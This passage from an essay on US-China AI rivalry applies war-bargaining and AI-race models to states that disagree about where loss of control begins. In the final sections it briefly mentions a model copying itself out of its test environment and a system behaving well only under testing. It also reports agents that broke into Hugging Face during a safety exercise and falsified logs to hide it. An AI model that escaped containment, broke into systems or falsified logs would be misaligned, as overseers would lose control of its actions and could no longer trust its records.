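States sometimes enforce limits on others that they don't observe themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of the United States, which has nuclear weapons and has acted to stop Iran from acquiring them. But the United States objects to Iran having the weapons, and Iran is far weaker. An AI that escapes control threatens everyone, no matter who built it. A state that objects on those grounds while building such an AI itself could perhaps still disable its rival's, but the limit would then apply only to the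 rival, and the danger would continue in the state's own laboratories. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would be willing to restrain itself in return for an American slowdown. If so, China could offer to halt its own work before making any threat.

### A third state that is more cautious still

With more than two states, a rule that lets each rival act on its own fear gives the most easily frightened state a veto. If a third state puts the danger threshold at 60 and otherwise faces the same costs as B, it starts to strike at 54.8, below B's stop line of 56.7. B, previously the more cautious state, then risks a strike on its own project at a level it considers safe.

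The problem grows with the number of states, even if none of them is biased. Suppose several governments estimate the threshold, and their estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the lower of two estimates will be about 6 points too low, and the lowest of ten will be about 15 points too low. Adding states therefore lowers the limit even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. It also creates more chances for the kind of error that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes, in which a government misreads normal activity as a threat and sabotages a project unnecessarily.

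Most governments could not exercise this veto, because their sabotage would rarely work and they would have much to fear from retaliation. Russia is the difficult case. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack, since it has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, including Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing their rivals' best models or disrupting their projects.

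A and B could respond by threatening the third state together, which would make striking riskier for it and raise its limit again. This would protect them from an unusually timid rival, but it would work equally well against one that was right about the danger.

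## The view that disagreement leads to war

A frightened state may threaten to attack a confident one to restrain it. If the confident state thinks the threat is a bluff, it carries on, and the frightened state must attack or live with a danger it finds intolerable. On a pessimistic view, this is the likely outcome whenever rivals disagree about where dangerous AI begins. This view takes its logic from a theory of war that is much older than the AI debate and concerns disagreement about who would win.

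### War from conflicting estimates

The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon 1995, *Rationalist Explanations for War*). In negotiations, a government will not accept less than it expects to gain by fighting. If both governments expect to win, a condition political scientists call mutual optimism, their demands add up to more than there is to share.

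Blainey blamed such disagreement largely on human weakness, including patriotic fervour, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon, a political scientist, asked whether governments without these faults could still end up at war. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it produces. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from doing so.

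In his example, two players divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. War is worth $30 to each player on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The general version is just as simple. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let p be the chance that A wins a war, and let the war cost A and B amounts c_A and c_B. A accepts any share above p − c_A. B lets A have any share below p + c_B. The range of possible deals therefore has a width of

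c_A + c_B

which is always above zero. The more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides would prefer to it.

Now suppose they disagree about A's chance of winning, which A puts at p_A and B puts at p_B. A demands at least p_A − c_A, and B concedes at most p_B + c_B. No deal satisfies both if

p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B

If A puts its chance of winning a war at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, A demands at least 0.6 of what is in dispute and B offers at most 0.5. They can't make a deal because the gap of 0.3 between their estimates exceeds their combined losses of 0.2. If each would lose 0.2 instead, A would accept 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.6, so they could make a deal despite the same disagreement.

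Fearon does not think this settles the matter, because rational governments should realise that A has only one true chance of winning. Even if each is optimistic, both should know that some deal would be better than war, and they have every reason to compare notes until they find it. He gives two main explanations for why they might fail:

- Each state has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state gains by seeming strong, so its rival can't take its word.
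- One state would have an incentive to break the deal later, and nobody could hold it to its promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some issues cannot be divided. States can usually link one issue to another or pay the other side. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war, although the war still began that year.

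### Whether rational states can stay optimistic

Private information does not obviously explain why two rational governments would go on disagreeing. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start from the same beliefs, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. This is because another rational person's estimate is evidence. If A learns that B puts A's chance of winning at only 0.4, A should consider that B may know something A does not.

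Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay applied similar reasoning to war in 2007. They argued that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational states if either state can stop the war by negotiating. An opponent's willingness to fight suggests that it is strong, so neither side should stay confident when the other refuses to back down. If the two could talk, at least one of them would make an offer that the other would accept before the fighting started.

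Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that a hotline with this power would produce absurd results. A state that liked the existing arrangement could prevent war forever by making one worthless offer after another. Its opponent could never fight without its consent, so the satisfied state would have no reason to concede anything. In real crises, a dissatisfied state can lose patience and attack.

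Their own model has one state make a single offer to an opponent who may be strong or weak. With the numbers used above, a strong opponent wins a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong opponent therefore accepts 0.6 or more, and a weak one accepts 0.3 or more. By offering 0.6, the state makes sure of peace and keeps 0.4. By offering 0.3, it keeps 0.7 if the opponent is weak but ends up in a war worth only 0.2 to it if the opponent is strong. The low offer is the better gamble as long as the chance that the opponent is strong is below

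0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

War follows if the state is confident enough to make the low offer and the opponent is strong enough to refuse it, even though both have behaved rationally. Slantchev and Tarar add that states may take dangerous steps to prove their strength, which can cause the war those steps were meant to prevent.

This shows that rational misjudgement can lead to war, but it is less clear whether it vindicates Blainey. In this model, only the opponent has private information, and the other state is betting that its offer will be accepted, which is different from expecting to win a war.

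The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam drop the assumption that rational states have the same priors, meaning the opinions they held before seeing the evidence. In their model, states with different priors can look at the same evidence and still disagree, and Aumann's theorem does not apply. The states' estimates move closer together as they fight, because they learn something from each battle about who is stronger.

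For AI, private information is a good explanation of disagreements about how far a project has advanced. A knows what its own systems can do, while B has to guess, and A may have reasons to hide or exaggerate its progress. Private information is a worse explanation of disagreements about the danger threshold. Laboratories hold some unpublished results, but neither government has secret evidence of where control would be lost, because nobody has reached that point. Both rely on arguments, analogies and experiments with weaker systems, and much of this material is public. If one government puts the threshold at 100 and the other at 80 after reading the same research, the most likely reason is that they have different priors.

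Fearon acknowledges that military analysts in different countries may judge a new technology differently because the world is complex. He excludes such disagreement from his theory because, on a strict definition of rationality, rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusion. That definition seems too strict for a technology whose most important effects nobody has observed.

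Disclosure can resolve a disagreement that comes from private information, but states with different priors could open every laboratory to each other and still disagree. Fighting would not resolve the disagreement either. A war over territory at least shows who is stronger, but if B destroys A's data centres at 77.5, nobody learns whether A's project was dangerous. A would still think the work was safe, and it would also have a reason for revenge. The dispute would begin again when A rebuilt.

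### Why a disagreement about danger leaves room for a deal

States that disagree about where dangerous AI begins are disagreeing about whether everyone will lose, not about which of them will win, as the states Blainey describes do. This changes the gains and losses they weigh when they bargain.

In the running illustration, A expects to gain about 9 by continuing at 77.5 (10 less 1% of 100), so it should agree to stop for any payment above 9. B sees a 40% chance of losing 100, so it should be willing to pay up to 40 for A to stop. If a payment is worth as much to A as it costs B, any payment between 9 and 40 would leave both better off by their own estimates.

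The disagreement creates most of this room. If B shared A's estimate, it would pay only about 1, less than A's price. The table shows how the room grows as the project advances.

| Capability level | Least A would accept to stop | Most B would pay | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2 | none |
| 70 | about 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 77.5 | 9 | 40 | 31 |
| 85 | 3 | 69 | 66 |

A deal first becomes possible at about 67, but under the costs assumed earlier, a strike becomes worthwhile for B only at 74.8. Between those points, B would rather pay than fight, and A would rather take the payment than continue.

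Instead of money, B could offer A access to technology or concessions on trade or territory. In return, A might only have to switch to a slower method. If states fight over the danger threshold when so many deals are available, the disagreement alone cannot be the reason.

### What closes the room

The simplest obstacle is that A may think B is bluffing and so see no room to negotiate. Mazarr gives another reason for A to dismiss the threat. He finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

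B could correct A's mistake by making a serious offer. No state would give up 15 to avoid an expected loss of 1, so an offer of 15 would be better evidence of fear than any speech. But A could still suspect B of wanting time to catch up, and B would gain that time whatever its motives.

B also has conflicting reasons to misstate its fear. When it threatens A, it wants to seem terrified, because a strike is worthwhile only if B puts the risk above 30%. When it bargains over a payment, it wants to seem only mildly worried, because A will charge more if it thinks B is frightened. If B says the risk is 15%, it may get a better price, but it also admits that it would not attack. A has heard both claims, so it has good reason to doubt them.

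Slantchev and Tarar's gamble can then reappear in a new form. Suppose A knows that B will strike if they fail to agree, but can't tell whether B puts the risk at 40% or 80%. A strike has an even chance of working and itself causes B a loss of 15, so B's expected loss from striking is 35 in the first case and 55 in the second. B would concede up to that much to avoid having to strike. A can safely ask for 35, or it can ask for 55 and risk an attack that would leave it 21 worse off than if it had never pursued the work. Asking for 55 is the better bet if A is more than about 74% sure that B puts the risk at 80%. So A can bring on an attack by overestimating B's fear as well as by dismissing it.

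The commitment problem is the hardest to solve. Suppose A accepts a payment and halts at 77.5, then spends the next year moving its data centres underground and dispersing its chips. The chance that a strike would work falls from 50% to 10%. B would then expect to gain 4 from attacking and lose 15, so A could resume work without fear of attack. B can foresee this when it considers the deal, so it may prefer to strike now, while the expected gain is 20, even though both states would be better off with a lasting halt.

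Fearon sees preventive war in the same way. He disagrees with the many writers who assume that a declining state will attack a rising rival simply because the balance of power is shifting. He argues that the rising state should be eager to buy peace while it is weak, by making concessions now and promising more later. War becomes rational only because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep those promises once it is strong.

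Disagreement about danger makes this problem much worse. If A came to share B's estimate of the risk, it would expect to lose 30 by continuing at 77.5, so it would keep its promise to halt without being forced to. If A remains confident, it will want to resume from the day it signs, and B will have to rely on inspection, on payments that end if A cheats, or on keeping A's project vulnerable. Payments in instalments help only if B would notice a breach before A had gone too far. The strongest argument that disagreement leads to war is therefore that it removes A's own reason for keeping an agreement.

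Fear of domination creates a commitment problem even if the two governments agree about everything. B would have to believe that A would never use a controllable superintelligence against it, and A could not reliably guarantee this. A state that fears both loss of control and domination must worry about a promise on each. A halt that reassured it about loss of control might also reassure it about domination, for as long as the halt lasted.

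### How likely preventive war over AI is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examined this question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The abstract of the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings.

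That reverses the roles in most discussions of MAIM, where the state that is behind attacks. It fits a case where the cautious state leads, stops first and then sees a less cautious rival catch up.

The report weighs four variables, according to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
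- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think change will be rapid and the first state to build it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can still hope to catch up and has less reason to attack. Clark concludes that informing leaders about the power of AI could make war more likely.

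All four variables concern power between states. A government that fears losing control of AI might attack even if it expected no shift in power. The finding that war is improbable may therefore not apply when rivals disagree about where dangerous AI begins. But while that fear would give a government more reason to attack, it would not make attacking a nuclear power less dangerous, and that danger is the main reason to expect restraint.

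Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will not fight over it, an attack might fail, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, the very rapid self-improvement that an intelligence recursion might produce. A race would also add to the existing danger of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

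The first of these reasons is not very reassuring in the long run. Complacency prevents an attack only until one government becomes alarmed, and governments are unlikely to become alarmed at the same time. Their estimates of the threshold are furthest apart when one is alarmed and the other is not.

It is also unclear whether uncertainty restrains leaders or provokes them. A RAND summary reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* allows for both, since leaders may hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is coming and a strike will still work later. If protection against a strike is improving faster than the evidence, B has to decide while still unsure.

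How much power is at stake is also uncertain. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to attack out of fear of domination.

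In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) list three conditions under which a state could race towards superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, it might keep its project secret, or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. In the third case, two governments that both expect to win the race have no reason to attack each other yet, but war becomes a danger when one of them realises that it is losing. In Blainey's account, by contrast, governments fight because both expect to win the war.

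AI could also cause the kind of disagreement Blainey originally described, over the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are unreliable, so rivals will probably judge the balance differently. Secret cyberattacks could make this worse, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. The rival could not easily reveal the intrusion, since the victim could then repair the damage.

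The bargaining formula suggests that conflicting estimates are much more likely to lead to sabotage than directly to a major war. Estimates of the chance of winning can differ by at most 1. If each side's losses in an all-out nuclear war would exceed half the value of what is at stake, which seems a very low estimate, no disagreement about who would win could rule out a deal. If each side's losses from covert sabotage were only 0.02 of that value, a difference of more than 0.04 in their estimates of its chance of success would be enough to rule one out.

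Sabotage could escalate into war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might convince itself that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, and they think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely. A government must also estimate how much harm escalation would do, and if it underestimates that harm, it may launch an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

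## The view that fear of shared ruin does not stop a race

A third view holds that fear of catastrophe gives a state much less reason to hold back than the previous two views assume. A government can be terrified of losing control of AI and still race, because it expects its rival to build the same system anyway and thinks holding back would leave it just as exposed to catastrophe. If so, disagreement about where danger begins does little harm, because agreement would not have stopped the race either.

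The case for this view comes from game theory, which studies what each player should do given what the others will do. Several models of AI races reach opposite conclusions, mostly because their assumptions differ about what happens when one state waits.

### The original model

Most of these models descend from one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how bad it is to lose to that rival compared with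 a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as leaves the second team with nothing to gain by overtaking it. For a lead of Δ, that level is

safety = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

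In this model, a disaster and defeat by a completely detested rival are both worth 0. That assumption makes racing look more sensible than it would to a government that considers extinction far worse than defeat.

### Why the cost of ruin drops out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, lets ruin be as terrible as anyone likes and finds that it still makes no difference. Two states compete to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the state that comes second keeps a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

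leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each state deploys once leading is better than following. The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. What remains is the condition

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which does not contain D at all.

A state with no rival would deploy only if its expected payoff from doing so were above zero, which requires

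V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys because it expects to lose even more by coming second.

Suppose, for illustration, that I is 10, S is 0 and π is 0.8. The race then begins at a prize of 12.5, however bad ruin would be. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only above a prize of 37.5 if D is 100, and only above 262.5 if D is 1,000. The gap between the two thresholds widens as ruin gets worse because only the upper one rises.

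Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike can expect to survive. The harm a nuclear war would do is therefore a reason to wait rather than strike, and greater harm deters more strongly.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. At a prize of 20 and a D of 100, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. If both states held back, each would get 0. The cancellation is correct as algebra, but it compares deploying first only with the rival deploying first.

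### What would close the suicide region

Tan's first remedy is a penalty that falls on the leader but not the follower. A state would post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. The December 2025 version of the paper has a formula that sets the necessary liability at zero in a winner-takes-all race. This cannot be right, since that is where the suicide region is a problem. A revision from May 2026 instead bases the collateral on what a planner who cared about both states would do. The planner counts the ruin twice, once for each state, so the necessary collateral is 2D. In the illustration that is 200, which raises the start of the race from 12.5 to 62.5.

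Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, though smaller sums would help, and that a leader might think dominance worth losing the deposit. There is also no authority above the United States and China that could collect it. A threat of sabotage might have some of the same effect without such an authority, because the damage would fall only on the state that went ahead.

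The second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser's share rose to 40% in the illustration, the race would again begin only at 62.5. Bova and colleagues reach a similar result with the older model, in which a pledge to give away part of the winnings has the same effect as lower enmity. The main difficulty, as they point out, is that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. This is a severe form of the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

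### When holding back lowers the risk

At a capability of 77.5 in the running illustration, state A puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and state B puts it at 40%. Suppose each state faces a deployment cost of 10 and a loss of 100 from ruin, and the winner takes the whole prize of 20.

| What happens | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The state deploys first | 8.8 | −38 |
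| Its rival deploys first | −1 | −40 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

If B is certain that A will deploy, B should deploy first, since −38 is slightly better than −40. B's fear cancels out of this comparison, so it has no effect on what B does.

If B is unsure, its fear matters a great deal. B's expected loss from waiting is 40 multiplied by the chance that A deploys, so B should deploy only if it puts that chance above 95%. Two states that both held B's estimate could therefore restrain each other quite easily, since each would wait as long as it saw more than a 5% chance that the other would wait.

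State A is confident and expects to gain 8.8 by deploying, so it deploys whatever State B does. If B understands A's beliefs, B deploys too. Two frightened states might have stopped, so the claim that disagreement does little harm fails in this example.

The cancellation can also fail when the rival is certain to deploy. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research. If A worked more slowly when nobody was chasing it, and B thought this would cut the risk from 40% to 35%, B would do better to wait, even though it would lose the race, because it would expect −35 from waiting and −38 from deploying.

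### The Saviour's Trap

In that example, each state thinks the two projects are equally dangerous. Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, and calls the result the "Saviour's Trap". If the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The severity of ruin affects the state's decision again, but it now favours racing. The state believes that by going first it replaces a dangerous deployment with a safer one, and the worse ruin would be, the more valuable that replacement seems.

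Suppose racing requires an investment (I) of 10, catastrophe would bring a loss (D) of 100, and a state gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe (π_self = 0.8). If it gives its rival's system the same chance, it will race only for a prize of at least 12.5. If it gives the rival's system a 75% chance, the minimum prize falls to 6.25, and at 70% it will race for no prize. When D is 1,000, a gap of one percentage point between the two estimates is enough to make it race for no prize. Tan concludes that the states most afraid of catastrophe may race fastest, and that an accident that made ruin look worse could speed them up.

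This belief is about who is more careful, so two governments could agree completely on where the danger threshold lies and still both fall into the trap if each considered itself more competent. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to let it go first, though governments rarely think this. Tan's evidence that anyone reasons like a saviour consists of statements by the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, so it only suggests that states might do the same.

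The first version of the paper assumes these unequal beliefs. In the revision, Tan adds that preliminary analysis suggests they could arise when states invest different amounts in safety research, and leaves the details to a companion paper. This makes the trap less dependent on states overrating their own safety, because one state really might be safer. It also suggests that the safer state could reduce the advantage of going first by sharing its methods, which would make its rival's project less dangerous. This works only if the safer state believes its rival will use them.

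Both versions assume that ruin would harm the two states equally. Tan names unequal harm as a limitation in the revision but does not model it.

### Four outcomes when states can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disagrees, arguing that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

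Two states each choose to race or pause. A pausing state takes maximum precautions and may still win. A racing state is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. This figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction are often about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of them see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state.

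The cost of catastrophe, the winner's advantage and the capability gap between the states together determine which of four situations they are in:

- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- In "Preemption", both race because each fears a rival's victory more than ruin.
- In "Trust", both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

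"Trust" is close to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the race for superintelligence.

The appendix gives formulas for the boundaries. In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) whose outcome depends fairly sharply on capability, equal states both race when C is below about 1.6. They are in "Trust" when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9. The boundaries also fall when the technology is more uncertain, because racing then increases the chance of winning by less.

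"Subversion" requires a clear leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Racing is worth the risk to the laggard if C is below about 3.6.

The leader may still prefer to pause. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because catastrophe now happens only if the laggard wins. The leader prefers to pause when C is above about 1.4, so the cost of ruin still affects its choice here, even against a rival that is certain to race. But the leader's fear restrains only the leader, and pausing makes the laggard more likely to win.

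The model uses a single value of C for both states and leaves differing beliefs about it to future work. But the appendix gives each state its own threshold, so we can insert different values and see what follows if each state knows the other's value.

| Who is ahead | Both states put C at 5 | Confident state puts C at 1, worried state at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both pause or both race | Both race |
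| The confident state | Both pause | Both pause or both race |
| The worried state | Both pause | Worried state pauses, confident state races |

Disagreement makes the outcome worse in every row. A confident state that is ahead can still agree to pause, because it will probably win without hurrying. If it is behind a worried leader, it races whatever the leader does. If neither state is ahead, the worried state joins the race, and it would pause alone only if it put C above about 8.9.

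These differences concern how bad a catastrophe would be. A state that put the probability of catastrophe well below 15% would have a similar incentive to race.

### What the models assume about waiting

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler game that can represent both sides of the dispute. Each of two countries either accelerates or keeps to a slower baseline. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than one half, of reaching AGI first.

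If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c anyway, so the cost cancels and accelerating is always better. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating creates the cost. It is then worthwhile only if

(0.5 − x) × (first-mover payoff − second-mover payoff) > c

When this condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, though they would be better off if neither did. When c is larger than the left side, they are in a coordination game, where joint restraint and a joint race are both stable.

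Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and x is 0.3. The boundary is then a cost, c, of 16. If both countries put c at 40, restraint is possible. If one puts it at 2, that country accelerates regardless and the other follows. Abraham and colleagues assume the two countries assess the risks the same way, and list differing perceptions as future work.

They also find that restraint is easier to sustain if countries choose repeatedly and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because a country that accelerates must then expect many rounds of racing in return. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

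In the RAND game, a single accelerating country creates the whole risk, so a frightened country gains nothing by holding back alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the risk depends on who wins, so holding back alone has some benefit. The second assumption seems more realistic when the frightened country is ahead, because it would build the first dangerous system itself if it kept racing. If it is far behind, its restraint may hardly change the risk, and the RAND game's assumption is a fair approximation.

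The lead also matters in the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. When the more capable firm's system passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

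If the risk above the threshold is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. At high levels, racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries between these levels and so favours restraint.

Their cooperative solution begins much like "Subversion", with the leader waiting while the laggard races. But the contest does not end when someone wins, so the leader can let the laggard catch up without losing the race. Once they are level, both advance no faster than safety allows.

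This depends on the laggard slowing down once it has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where the safety threshold is, and a laggard that believed the threshold was much higher would have no reason to stop at the leader's level.

### What better information changes

In the original 2016 model, teams can increase the risk of disaster by learning more about their positions in the race. A team that knows its rival is just behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh write that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety in a 2024 paper. Abraham and colleagues cite the same paper among work on ways to promote cooperation, in this case by changing what the racers know.

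Secrecy can also make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that this happens when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Tan expects monitoring to help early on, because a state that sees its rival is years from deployment has time for safety work. Near the end of the race, however, monitoring could provoke a trailing state to sprint if it sees that it is about to lose.

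These results all concern information about capabilities, but information about a rival's beliefs can be dangerous for a different reason. In the earlier example, B waits as long as it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that A will hold back. If A convinces B that it sincerely puts the risk at 1%, B learns that A is not reckless, but also that waiting is pointless, so B should try to deploy first.

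## The view that restraint can do without an agreed threshold

On the fourth view, two governments can keep disagreeing about where loss of control begins, as long as they agree on what each will do when particular signs of trouble appear. They also need some assurance about the other fear, that the winner of the race will crush the loser. Different writers have worked on these two requirements, mostly separately.

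### Common terms and response levels

Liu Chong directs the centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He published a proposal on 28 September 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to start an AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents.

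Liu argues that AI is developing too fast for anyone to fix a lasting line between safe and unsafe systems. He would give up looking for a general red line, track how the risk changes and match the level of response to it. The two countries would begin with vocabulary, so that officials, companies and researchers on both sides mean the same thing when they discuss:

- how much autonomy makes a model dangerous
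- which behaviour by a model counts as a security incident
- when to slow or stop training

Liu wants a minimum of joint risk management that keeps working even if competition gets worse. Neither country would have to change its industrial policy or hand over core technology. Choi reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that Liu puts mutual understanding ahead of comprehensive rules because the risks of superintelligence are changing so quickly.

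The last item on Liu's list, when to stop training, amounts to a threshold. Two governments that agreed on it would have settled most of what they disagree about. But his scheme lets them start with easier questions and revise the answer as evidence comes in.

Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, likewise writes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that nobody can yet give standard answers about how the risks will develop, and she considers this an important reason to talk. She suggests that the two countries report major incidents to each other and rehearse extreme scenarios together. After the Washington summit, however, Li called in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* for clear red lines around high-risk behaviour. Governments could agree on such lines while disagreeing about the danger threshold, because the lines concern conduct rather than a level of capability.

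A proposal from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, combines the two approaches. The think tank wants the governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would lead them to slow its development.

### Why disagreement can make a deal easier

In the running example, A puts the risk of catastrophe from a project at a capability of 77.5 at about 1%, while B puts it at 40%. Suppose both accept that a warning sign, such as a model copying itself out of its test environment, would appear 50% of the time if the project had passed the danger threshold and 5% of the time if it had not. A agrees to test for the sign and to halt if it appears.

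A expects to see the sign about 6% of the time. If it appears, A's estimate of the risk rises to 11%, which is above its tolerance of 10%. A would then want to stop anyway, so by its own estimates it loses nothing by making the promise.

B sees a 23% chance that the test will find the sign, in which case B gets the halt it wants. If the test finds nothing, B's estimate falls to 26%, below the 30% at which it would strike. Either way, B has no reason to attack, and neither government has conceded anything about where the threshold lies.

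The deal is fragile. If the sign appeared in only a fifth of the dangerous cases, B's estimate would be 36% after a clean test, and B would strike. A system that behaved well only during testing could easily make the sign that rare. Even with the better test, B faces a 26% risk but tolerates only 1%.

### Disagreement about which level applies

The example also assumes that the two states interpret the sign in the same way. If A thinks the event was an engineering mistake, equally likely whether or not the threshold is near, its estimate stays at about 1% and it sees no reason to halt, while B's estimate rises to 87%. The states still disagree about whether the threshold is near, now because they disagree about what the event meant.

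The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how this could happen. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Given the known facts, a cautious government could call this dangerous autonomy, while a confident one could call it a badly isolated test.

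Even the mildest response, notifying the other government, needs an agreed threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments could recognize such harm without sharing a theory of AI risk. But this criterion would miss the events that matter most to B, which would happen inside a laboratory before anyone was hurt.

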